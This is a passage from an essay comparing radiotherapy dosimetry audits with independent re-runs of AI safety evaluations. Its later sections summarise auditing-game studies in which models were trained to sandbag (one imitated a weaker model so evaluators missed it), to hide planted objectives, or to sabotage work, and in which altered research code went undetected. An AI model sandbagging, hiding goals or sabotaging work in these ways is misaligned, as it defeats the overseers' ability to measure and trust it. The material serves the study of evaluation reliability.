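Part of the remaining gap arises because Kry and colleagues rounded each ratio to two decimal places, so a beam that was off by 5.4% could still pass. Most of the gap probably comes from excluding known mistakes in handling the dosimeters, since these are among the most common causes of a failed IAEA audit. If so, the 12% and 4% are the rates at which first comparisons disagree, and the 1.6% is a better estimate of how often the beam itself is wrong. Anyone who reported a failure rate for re-runs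 of AI evaluations would have to say which of these two kinds of rate they meant.

The 0.4% may be too low for European hospitals in general. Trial centres are a select group, and Hurkmans and colleagues acknowledge that some may have sent in only some of their results. Centres had a reason to leave out failures, since they can't use a failing combination of machine type and beam energy in a trial.

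### The Exeter overdoses

A high pass rate can hide a rare but very large error, as happened in Britain in 1988. Physicists were taking an ionization chamber and a plastic phantom to all 64 of the country's radiotherapy centres. *A dosimetric intercomparison of megavoltage photon beams in UK radiotherapy centres* (Thwaites, Williams and colleagues, 1992) reports that 97% of the beams were within 3% of the stated dose, but that one measurement was instrumental in discovering a large discrepancy. *Radiotherapy dosimetry audit* (Clark, Aird and colleagues, 2015) describes the discrepancy as a major calibration error on a cobalt machine, which had given a significant number of patients 25% too much radiation.

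Neither paper names the hospital, but it was almost certainly the Royal Devon and Exeter. Staff there installed a new cobalt source on 12 February 1988, and the calibration that followed was wrong. According to Public Health England's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting*, nobody calibrated the beam independently, and 207 patients received a 25% overdose over five months.

Accounts differ on how the error was discovered. A health minister told the British Parliament on 25 July that staff had noticed side effects in a few patients, checked the machine on 12 July and found the error at once (Hansard, 1988). The local MP, Tony Speller, said that patients had complained of burns for months, that the hospital's own recheck in July had missed the error, and that a national check then found it (Hansard, 1990).

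The later version is more likely to be right about the national check, because it fits what the physicists published. The minister spoke less than two weeks after the discovery and gave the number of patients as 153, which turned out to be too low. Both versions could be partly true if staff were already worried when the visiting physicist measured the beam. If Speller is right about the failed recheck, Exeter is an especially clear case of an error that a hospital could not detect on its own, but he seems to be the only source for that claim.

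A visitor made the Exeter comparison with an ionization chamber, not a mailed dosimeter. A mailed dosimeter would easily have revealed a 25% error, which is five times the usual limit, but with one audit a year, the error could have lasted longer than it did. It therefore makes sense for the IAEA to give priority to hospitals that have just replaced a cobalt source.

### Did the audits cause the improvement?

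It is unclear how much the audits contributed to the rise in the IAEA's pass rate from 50% to 96–97%. Hospitals also bought accelerators, adopted better calibration protocols and trained their physicists better over the same period, and there was no control group of similar hospitals that went without audits. The IAEA credits technical progress and a growing interest in quality assurance as well as regular audits. Clark and colleagues give a similarly mixed explanation for Britain, where simpler protocols and formal quality management arrived alongside the audits. Kry and colleagues say the reason for the improvement since 2010 is not obvious, because there were no major changes in protocols during those years. They suggest better training and greater familiarity with the protocols, with feedback from audits as a possible contributor.

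The early audits covered only cobalt machines, and about half passed. In 2008–2018, 88% of cobalt beams passed, so the switch to accelerators can't fully explain the rise in the pass rate.

Hospitals that the IAEA had audited before also did better than newcomers. In the ten years to 2018, 96% of results from regular participants were acceptable, compared with 88% from first-time participants. The audits may have caused this difference, but regular participants may also be better-run hospitals, and they have had practice handling the dosimeters.

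Izewska and Andreo (2000), in *The IAEA/WHO TLD postal programme for radiotherapy hospitals*, found that 65% of hospitals passed on their first audit, against more than 80% of those with a previous one. The pass rate among first-time participants has since risen by 23 percentage points, even though these hospitals had never had an IAEA audit. That rise is much larger than today's 8-point gap between newcomers and regulars. Some newcomers may have learned from national audits or from colleagues at audited hospitals, but much of the improvement probably had other causes.

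European results are mixed. Hurkmans and colleagues cite a 1994 study of 125 beams in which all 15 that were off by more than 6% came from centres with no audit in the previous five years, though here too the centres that sought audits may have been the more careful ones. In their own data, they saw no clear improvement over time among centres that submitted more than one report, but so few beams were off by more than 5% that there was little room to improve. They suggest that trials could drop the output audit without losing quality, since most problems in trials now arise elsewhere, for example in how doctors outline the tumour. The eight beams that went wrong after passing an earlier audit are a reason for caution, as are the roughly 230 new machines that, according to Ibbott and colleagues, institutions in US trials install each year.

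The best evidence that audits change anything comes from follow-up. If an auditor reports a discrepancy, the physicist then finds a wrong factor in the worksheet, and the next result is correct, the audit very likely led to the correction. Follow-up raises the IAEA's pass rate from 96–97% to about 99%, although some of those hospitals pass the second time only because they set up the dosimeter properly. Audits therefore get particular errors corrected, but nobody can say how much of the fifty-year rise in pass rates is due to them.

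A programme of AI re-runs could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing at random which evaluations to re-run in its first year, then comparing error rates a year later between the evaluations it re-ran and those it did not. There are too few leading developers to randomise by company. Randomising by evaluation would give a less reliable comparison, because a developer that learned of an error in one evaluation might well check its others.

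## Who checks the checker

An audit depends on the accuracy of the auditor's own measurement. If the dosimeter reader in an auditor's laboratory gave values 6% too low, the auditor would fail thousands of well-calibrated beams, and physicists would search for faults that did not exist. The second condition of the argument from analogy is that an outsider can measure the same quantity independently and reliably. Dosimetry auditors mostly meet this condition, as decades of data show, but AI evaluators have only partial substitutes for such a measurement.

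### Two chains from one standard

A measurement is traceable only if every comparison in the chain back to a primary standard has a known uncertainty. A primary standard for dose is an instrument, such as a calorimeter, that determines dose from basic physical quantities and so doesn't need calibration against another dosimeter. National primary laboratories and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris keep such instruments.

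For most hospitals, a secondary laboratory calibrates the chamber, using a reference chamber that a primary laboratory has calibrated. The result is N, the factor the hospital's physicist uses in every calibration. The IAEA and the World Health Organization set up an international network of secondary laboratories in 1976, and the IAEA calibrates countries' measurement standards free of charge.

The auditor's dosimeters are also calibrated against an outside standard. MD Anderson's *Dosimetry Process* describes how Radiation Dosimetry Services, the voluntary programme in Houston, does this. Every week, staff irradiate standard capsules at an accredited calibration laboratory whose doses are traceable to NIST, the American national standards institute. They read these capsules at the beginning, middle and end of each session to calibrate the system, and read a control capsule mid-session to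 check whether the reader is stable.

The two chains end in different instruments. The hospital measures electric charge in air, and the auditor measures light from a crystal, so a broken chamber or a faulty light detector affects only one side of the comparison. But the chains meet further up. A hospital that sends its chamber to MD Anderson's calibration laboratory relies on the same laboratory as Radiation Dosimetry Services. In a country whose national standard the IAEA has calibrated, hospitals and the IAEA's auditors both depend on the IAEA's laboratory. An error in a shared link shifts the stated and measured doses together, so their ratio stays the same.

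| Where the error is | Effect on the audit ratio | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's calibration | Shifts for that hospital | The mailed audit |
| The auditor's reading system | Shifts for every hospital | Tests of the auditor |
| A secondary laboratory that only the hospitals use | Shifts for all hospitals it serves | The mailed audit, or an audit of the laboratory |
| A secondary laboratory that hospital and auditor share | None | Tests of the auditor by someone outside that chain |
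| One country's primary standard, if both use it | None | Comparison with other primary laboratories |
| All primary standards in the same direction | None | Nothing in the audit system |

### How auditors get tested

The main test is a reference irradiation, which is roughly a mailed audit in reverse. A laboratory gives the auditor's dosimeters a dose it knows very accurately, then compares the auditor's reading with that dose. Between 1996 and 2018, the international bureau and eight primary laboratories carried out 428 of these tests for the IAEA. The ratio of the two doses averaged 1.001, with a standard deviation of 0.8%, and every result fell between 0.968 and 1.029. Other audit networks and a few academic radiotherapy centres provided another 740, with a mean of 1.000 and a standard deviation of 1.0%.

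If the 428 results are independent, their average has a random uncertainty of only about 0.04%, so the IAEA's system had practically no lasting bias. Errors in opposite directions in different years could cancel in the average, and a temporary bias of half a percent could easily go undetected in these data. A bias of 5%, enough to fail many good beams, could hardly have gone unnoticed, because no single result was off by more than 3.2%.

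A blind test is stricter because the auditor does not know the dose in advance and so can't adjust a reading towards it, even unconsciously. The IAEA offers both kinds of test to national audit centres. MD Anderson takes part every year and reports a mean difference of 0.73% from the IAEA's doses over the past five years. If this difference always has the same sign, it shifts every hospital's result by about a seventh of the 5% tolerance. Most hospitals would get the same outcome, but the shift could decide a borderline case.

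Two auditors can measure the same dose and still differ on whether a beam passes. Kry and colleagues point out that some programmes round the ratio to two decimal places before judging it and others do not. A beam at 0.947 would therefore pass with one auditor and fail with another. The organisations that check radiotherapy in clinical trials have formed a harmonisation group, which is working to make such practices consistent.

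The IAEA also mails dosimeters to the secondary laboratories, with a tighter limit of 3.5%. An error there is more serious than an error in a hospital because it passes to every chamber the laboratory calibrates. From 1997 to 2018 the IAEA checked 1,379 beam calibrations at 80 laboratories, and 34 (2.5%) were outside the limit. So even calibration laboratories make errors they do not notice. According to the IAEA, follow-up typically explains and corrects all of them.

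### What a shared standard hides

The limit of all this testing is easiest to see if one splits a result into three parts:

x = T + b + e

Suppose each person reports x = T + b + e, where T is the true value, b is an error that everyone shares, and e is that person's own error. When two people compare results, T and b cancel, leaving a difference of e₁ − e₂. Comparison can therefore expose individual errors but not b, however many people take part.

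Suppose a primary laboratory's 1.00 Gy is really 1.02 Gy. A hospital that relies on this standard gives a dosimeter 2.04 Gy and states 2.00 Gy. The auditor's reference capsules rely on the same standard, so they have also received 2% more than their labels indicate, and the auditor reads 2.00 Gy as well. The ratio of measured to stated dose is 1.00 and the beam passes, while every patient gets 2% more radiation than the doctor ordered.

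Primary laboratories guard against this by maintaining their own standards and comparing them. The reference irradiations also give some protection, because a laboratory whose gray was 5% too large would have stood out among the nine. An error in a physical constant that all of them use would still go undetected.

Radiotherapy can largely tolerate a shared error of this kind, because doctors learned what 60 Gy does to a tumour by treating patients with beams calibrated against the same standards. If everyone's gray had always been 2% too large, "60 Gy" would still refer to the treatment that worked. For this purpose, hospitals mainly need to measure dose consistently with one another and with their own past practice.

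AI developers have no comparable clinical record. Nobody has tracked what happened after the release of hundreds of models that scored 0.4 on a virology test and hundreds that scored 0.8. If all evaluators underestimate a model's capability by the same amount, there is no past experience to compensate for the error. Correctness therefore matters more in AI evaluation than in dosimetry, but is also much harder to establish, because "dangerous capability" has no unit and no laboratory holds a primary standard for it.

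### Agreement among evaluators

One substitute is to have several evaluators test the same model and compare their results. Laboratories in many fields do this in proficiency tests, where an organiser sends them identical samples and compares each result with an assigned value. If the organiser prepared the samples, say by adding a known amount of lead to blood, the assigned value does not depend on the participants' results. If nobody knows the right answer, the organiser may use the participants' average, and then the test only shows who differs from the rest.

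Evaluators of a new AI model are in that second position. Government AI safety institutes have still run joint tests, which are useful because a wrong setting, a bug in one team's grading script or a misread instruction would show up as a difference between teams.

But AI evaluators often use the same published tasks and similar software, and they may use the same AI model to grade answers and the same restricted interface to reach the model being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for developers, warns that without deeper access outsiders may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo is not neutral, because it would benefit from such access, but the point seems right. An evaluator who can only send prompts tests the model in much the same way as the developer, but can change fewer settings.

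Averaging can even be misleading. Suppose five evaluators score a model between 0.40 and 0.43 on a set of hacking tasks, and a sixth, who spent longer on the scaffold, gets 0.70. In a chemistry proficiency test, the sixth laboratory would have to explain its result. Here the sixth evaluator is probably closest to the truth, because a model can fail at tasks it is able to do but can't keep solving hard problems that are beyond it. This assumes that the transcripts contain real solutions and that the model had not seen the answers in training.

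An outsider needs no primary standard to show that a model has an ability, because getting the model to use it is enough. Low scores cannot prove that the ability is missing, however many of them match.

### Models with a planted property

The equivalent of blood with a known amount of lead is a model with a known hidden property. In a test called an auditing game, researchers train the property into a model, give the model to evaluators without telling them what the property is, and score them on whether they find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first large auditing game, in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which involved exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model.

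*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could unless the input contained a particular cue. The other three were harmless, although some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

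The second team judged one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed" was one that turned out to be sandbagging. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, having corrected its verdict on two models but dropped a correct suspicion about another. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average.

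This result also shows why agreement among evaluators is not enough. One of the sandbagging models imitated the output of a real, weaker model. Ten evaluators who gave it the same tests with ordinary prompts would probably have reported similar scores that were all too low.

Training came closer to a separate route. When Taylor and colleagues trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, the model regained its full performance. This worked for every sandbagging model they tried. The method was good for measuring what a model could do, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, which made it unreliable for identifying which models were sandbagging. An outside evaluator would need permission to train the model, and models that hid their abilities for reasons of their own might resist the training more than these did.

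One defeat does not prove that evaluators in general are bad at this, because it involved only one team, and its opponents were free to build models specifically to fool it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff did much better on an easier problem. They ran a lighter version of the company's usual pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly.

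The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some of them deleted data or stated their aim in their written reasoning. Even so, the agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and got lost when the agent summarised thousands of them. An outsider who re-ran this audit and compared only the average scores would have reproduced Anthropic's numbers and missed two saboteurs.

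Of these exercises, this one comes nearest to a reference irradiation, because it tested a procedure that a developer uses. It was far smaller, though, than the IAEA's set of 428 reference irradiations. An evaluator who is right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in twenty attempts. An evaluator would have to judge 59 planted or harmless models in a row without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that they are right at least 95% of the time.

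Human evaluators can't easily supply such numbers, because they can play each game only once before they know the answer, while AI evaluators can play it as often as needed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator played the 2025 game described above and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it could pool the findings of many parallel runs. Those rates may overstate the investigator's ability, since its developers had also used this game to improve it.

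Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. Their AI investigator, a small model, had ten guesses at each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

A more lasting problem is that the investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder or a tougher method. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest, although both involved the same 14 behaviours.

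Dosimetry has a similar problem because dosimeters respond differently to different beams, but auditors can measure the difference and correct for it. Nobody can yet do this for evaluators, because nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour most resembles how a real one would arise. An evaluator's success rate on planted models therefore measures skill on those models, so a high rate is only mildly reassuring, although a low one is a clear warning.

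Scoring can also miss real faults. The *AuditBench* models kept any quirks they had before the researchers modified them, so an investigator could report one of these and get no credit for it. This problem doesn't arise with a dosimeter, because the laboratory that irradiated it knows the full dose.

### Testing whether auditors can find flawed work

The planted fault can also be in the evaluation instead of the model, which is closer to what a dosimetry audit looks for. *Auditing Sabotage Bench*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains 11 altered versions of the code from nine published AI safety studies. Each version has a small change that reverses a main finding but leaves the description of the method the same. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises the results.

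An auditor's score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen altered version as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AI auditor, which could run the experiments itself, scored 0.77. The 31 human participants, who had two hours and help from a language model, scored 0.68. Auditors usually caught plain errors in code or mathematics but rarely caught changes to prompts, data or training settings, where any single choice can look reasonable.

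The auditors caught errors that resemble a hospital's miscopied factor but missed ones that resemble weak elicitation, the kind that matters most in AI evaluation. Weak elicitation can happen without any intention to deceive. The evidence is thin, since there were only 11 altered versions and one person designed the human-made changes. A later study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), points the same way. It gave 25 human auditors records of the research process, AI assistance and five guesses at what had gone wrong, and they still struggled.

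### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an institution instead of a test object. They want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialities. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of how good the audits are.

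A body like this could do a good deal to curb careless or compliant auditing by checking that auditors ran the tests they reported, kept proper records and had no financial tie to the developer. But an inspector who reads an auditor's files learns only whether the auditor followed the standards. If the standards prescribe weak elicitation, every accredited auditor will underestimate the same models, and the inspector will find their paperwork in order. The inspector can therefore reduce e, but b will stay the same or grow as auditors adopt a common method.

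It is also unclear who would check the new body. In dosimetry, the sequence of checks ends with an instrument that measures a rise in temperature, and anyone with the skill and money can build another. With a supervisory board for AI, the sequence would have to end with expert judgement.

The proposal would be stronger if the board also ran blind tests, as the IAEA does for national audit centres. It could commission models with planted faults from several independent teams, mix them with the ordinary models that auditors receive, and publish how often each auditor found the fault and how often it raised a false alarm. It would have to keep replacing the models, because auditors would learn to recognise them. Brundage and colleagues already suggest withdrawing accreditation as a penalty, and a poor record in these tests would be a fairer reason to do so than poor record-keeping. The tests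 would still cover only the kinds of fault that the teams had thought to plant.

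## Fixing the conditions so that two results can be compared

Two accurate instruments will give different readings if people set them up differently. The third condition of the argument from analogy is therefore that both sides can agree on a set-up and keep to it. Dosimetry auditors manage this with a plastic stand and a few pages of instructions, although hospitals still make mistakes. Re-running an AI safety evaluation would require holding at least nine things constant, and an outsider can control only some of them.

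### What the instruction sheet fixes

The dose per monitor unit falls with distance from the source and, beyond the first few centimetres, with depth in water. It rises with the width of the beam, because a wider beam scatters more radiation onto the dosimeter. The IAEA's *Instruction Sheet, Data Sheet and Results Reporting Form*, a template for national audit programmes, covers all three. The capsule goes 10 cm deep in water, in a vertical beam 10 cm square, and should receive 2 Gy.

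Hospitals use their own usual distance, but they define it in two ways. Some measure from the source to the surface of the water, and others measure to the capsule itself. If the usual distance is 100 cm, the capsule is 110 cm from the source in the first set-up and 100 cm in the second. By the inverse square law, the nearer capsule gets about a fifth more dose from the same machine setting:

(110 ÷ 100)² = 1.21

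A physicist who calculates for one set-up and then uses the other will be wrong by about 20%, even if the machine is perfectly calibrated. Kry and colleagues mention confusing the two distances as one way a hospital can spoil an audit.

A mistake about depth can be even worse. The template includes a warning that the capsule should get 2 Gy at 10 cm, not at the shallower depth where the dose peaks. In a common type of X-ray beam, the dose at 10 cm is only about two thirds of the peak, so a physicist who missed the warning would give the capsule roughly 1.3 Gy. Filling the tank with water a centimetre too high would reduce the dose by about 4%, which is most of the 5% tolerance.

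The stand also absorbs some radiation. In ionization chamber tests, the IAEA found that the stand's plastic tube lowered the dose by about 1.7% in a cobalt beam and 0.5% in a high-energy X-ray beam. Every hospital uses the same stand, so auditors can measure this effect once for each type of beam and correct for it.

These numbers help explain why a wrong set-up is among the most common causes of a bad IAEA result. Staff are doing an unfamiliar job with equipment they don't otherwise use, and small slips produce errors as large as the tolerance. National programmes that adopted the IAEA's method had similar trouble, including audits done with the wrong beam energy or depth. One programme found so many mistakes in the first run of a more complicated audit that it held a workshop for the hospitals, after which the results improved significantly.

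The template has two safeguards against such mistakes. The first is the data sheet: if it reveals a wrong set-up, auditors can correct or discard the result. The second is a spare capsule with a white mark, which travels with the others but which the hospital must not irradiate. It shows whether anything in transport or storage affected the capsules.

Under the template's instructions, staff also use a machine that is in clinical use or ready for it, and calculate the setting as they would for a tumour 10 cm deep. The conditions are artificial, but the machine and the calculation method are the ones used for patients.

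### Nine settings to hold constant

For an AI evaluation, the equivalent of the instruction sheet would need to cover at least the following.

| Condition | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Further training can add or remove abilities, and a cheaper version may solve less |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter or a habit of refusing can hide what the model knows |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the task) | Advice to plan and check answers can raise the score, and instructions to be cautious can lower it |
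| Tools and scaffold | A model that can run code or keep notes may solve tasks it would otherwise fail |
| Computing budget | A low limit cuts the model off before it finishes |
| Number of attempts | More tries give more chances of success |
| Sampling settings | More randomness in the choice of words makes single answers less dependable but repeated answers more varied |
| Grader | Strict and lenient graders can mark the same answer differently |
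| Treatment of refusals | A refusal can count as a failure, as a success or not at all |

Evaluators can write such a sheet. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. It isn't a safety evaluation, but outsiders have repeated developers' tests on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the full prompt, including advice to make a plan and verify the answer. A model can use up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that it reads and writes) and has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Each piece of code can run for at most 30 seconds, and a missing answer scores zero. The page also lists the version numbers of the mathematical software. These conditions are about as specific as the IAEA's instructions.

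Developers often publish much less. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported how often the model made things up on OpenAI's own test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card gave barely any details of this test, not even the number of questions. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test from that description.

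The same launch shows how much the computing budget can matter. OpenAI first gave an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 5.5% on its version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and then changed the score to 11.5%. It later told Forlini that the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy, and that it might go back to 5.5%. The lower score is probably the right one for comparing products, but the higher one is better for judging what thieves could do if they stole the model and ran it however they liked.

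The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, P is 0.65. One tester could therefore report 10% and another 65% for the same model on the same tasks, and both would be correct. Real gains are usually smaller, because some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that unlimited runs would still leave at least 30% of the problems unsolved.

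The right way to count successes in a safety evaluation depends on what an attacker could do. A hacker can try ten break-ins and see which one works, but someone with ten different recipes for a pathogen can't easily check which one works. A single success among ten answers therefore means less in the second case.

Sampling settings interact with the number of attempts allowed. The best known is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. A tester may prefer a low temperature when allowing one attempt, but get more successes from a higher one when allowing many. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, notes that the effect of such settings may show only when somebody repeats the test. It also warns that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

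Results can also differ because of the graders. Korea's and Singapore's AI safety institutes jointly tested whether AI agents could do routine office work without leaking data. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data. A grader who checked only the finished work would pass such an agent, while one who checked for leaks would fail it.

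The answer key can also be wrong. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Two testers who both used the old key would have agreed on a wrong score. If one had used the old key and the other the new one, they could have got different scores for the same model.

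Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about viruses, refuses 20 and answers 56 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 56% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the tester leaves them out. In a test of whether the model resists misuse, the refusals would count in its favour. A developer could easily forget to say which rule it used, and a 14-point gap between its score and an independent tester's would then look like an error.

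An outsider can choose some of these settings, such as the prompt and the number of attempts, but the developer controls the model version and the safeguards, and may limit the computing budget. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, and admits that both are often difficult to get. It adds that some techniques depend on trade secrets. Developers have an interest in stressing these obstacles, but an outsider without the right version still cannot do a proper re-run.

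In a mailed audit, the auditor uses the marked capsule to check whether something other than the beam has affected the result. An evaluator could run a similar check by testing an older, freely downloadable model alongside the new one, using the developer's published settings. If the developer had tested the same old model and the two scores for it disagreed, the two set-ups would differ somehow, and neither side should draw conclusions about the new model yet.

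### The gap over o3

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester is over OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, when most rivals scored about 2%. Epoch AI tested o3 in April 2025, just after its release, and got about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's result differed from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, given the model more computing time, or tested it on different problems. An early edition of the test had 180 problems, and the one Epoch AI used had 290.

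If the 180 problems were among the 290, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if the model had failed all 110 additional problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to about 29 correct answers.

Computing time probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said at the time that the company got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later result. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version scored 76% on a different reasoning test with a limited compute budget and 88% without the limit.

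The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. Independent tests described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* support this, as the released o3 did significantly worse than the December version.

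So the gap came from some mixture of different test conditions and a different model version, and there is no good evidence of an error. OpenAI's figure was probably accurate for the model and settings it tested, but it was a poor guide to the model that people could use four months later. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed, because Epoch AI changed several things at once and did not have the December version.

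*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath and Epoch AI got 11%. By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI would have got at least about 20% if only the set of problems had changed, so the scaffold, the computing time or the version must have mattered here as well. Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

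Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. If OpenAI had trained a model on those solutions (nobody has shown that it did), both testers would have got scores that were too high, and neither re-run could have revealed the error. Epoch AI's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions. A re-run on new problems is less exact than a re-run on the same ones, but it can expose this kind of shared error.

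### When the conditions explain everything

A later case is much easier to interpret. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, itself ran the model with two scaffolds. It reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

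The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The same organisation tested the same model on the same environments, so the 37-point gap almost certainly comes from the scaffold. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000 and the other cost $26,000, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap.

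ARC Prize also reproduced OpenAI's number, so we know OpenAI didn't make it up or miscalculate it. Both scores came from using a scaffold, or "harness", though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the more honest figure. The standard scaffold, which produced the 62.7%, is fairer for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's higher score would be more relevant to whether a model could do something dangerous, provided that a user could obtain the same scaffold.

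Developers' own figures also change when they repeat or revise them. Over the day of the launch and the next, OpenAI changed the score it listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. This level has 41 private problems, so the first change amounts to four problems and the second to two. OpenAI told Forlini that scores move by a few points with the exact version, the scaffold and the run, but did not say which of these applied to Fable. Developers usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so the cause may just have been a different source. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, sensibly suggested that companies should report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

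### Outside tests that are not re-runs

All these cases concern general ability, except the change to the ExploitBench score. Published strict re-runs of safety evaluations seem to be very rare. Outsiders test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but mostly with their own methods.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, which addressed one of the nine conditions. But each ran its own tests, so there was no earlier score to compare with the new one. The exercise did show how much refusals matter. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which models score better depends on how the scoring rule weighs refusals against mistakes.

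Government institutes have come closer to fixing the conditions. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks, one of them a set of school mathematics problems. Anyone can download this model, so the institutes could all use the same version and choose their own sampling settings. NIST said the aim was to explore questions of method, not to produce new safety results.

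The institutes held a second exercise in February 2025. A third followed in July with participants from eight countries and the European Commission, according to UK AISI. It examined AI agents, with one group of tests on leaked information and fraud and another on cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). These exercises are good practice for re-runs and resemble the comparisons that dosimetry laboratories make among themselves. They can't show how often developers' claims are wrong, because they didn't check any.

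Tests before release follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside laboratories apply their own methods to early versions of a model. For GPT-5, those working on biology and cybersecurity tested it both with and without safeguards, which gave them a better view of the model's abilities than a customer would get. But an early version may differ from the released one, and the laboratories' tests differ from OpenAI's, so if a result disagreed with OpenAI's own score, it would be hard to tell why.

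OpenAI has also had outsiders review a method without repeating the work. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI showed outside experts its methods and results and changed the procedure after their comments. The IAEA does something similar when it checks a hospital's arithmetic from the data sheet. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, it can't catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

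We therefore can't tell from the public record how often developers get their safety scores wrong. Where there are two numbers to compare, different conditions or versions are enough to explain the difference. This is weak evidence that developers calculate carefully, because an outsider who can't match the conditions would probably miss all but the largest mistakes.

### Copying the test or trying harder

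An auditor with good access still has to choose between copying the developer's conditions and trying to elicit better performance from the model. The Frontier Model Forum treats the first as "confirmation" and the second as a check of "robustness". A model's score under the developer's conditions is a different quantity from its best possible performance. Radiotherapy auditors don't face this choice, because a beam's output under reference conditions has one true value, which doesn't depend on the skill of the physicist measuring it.

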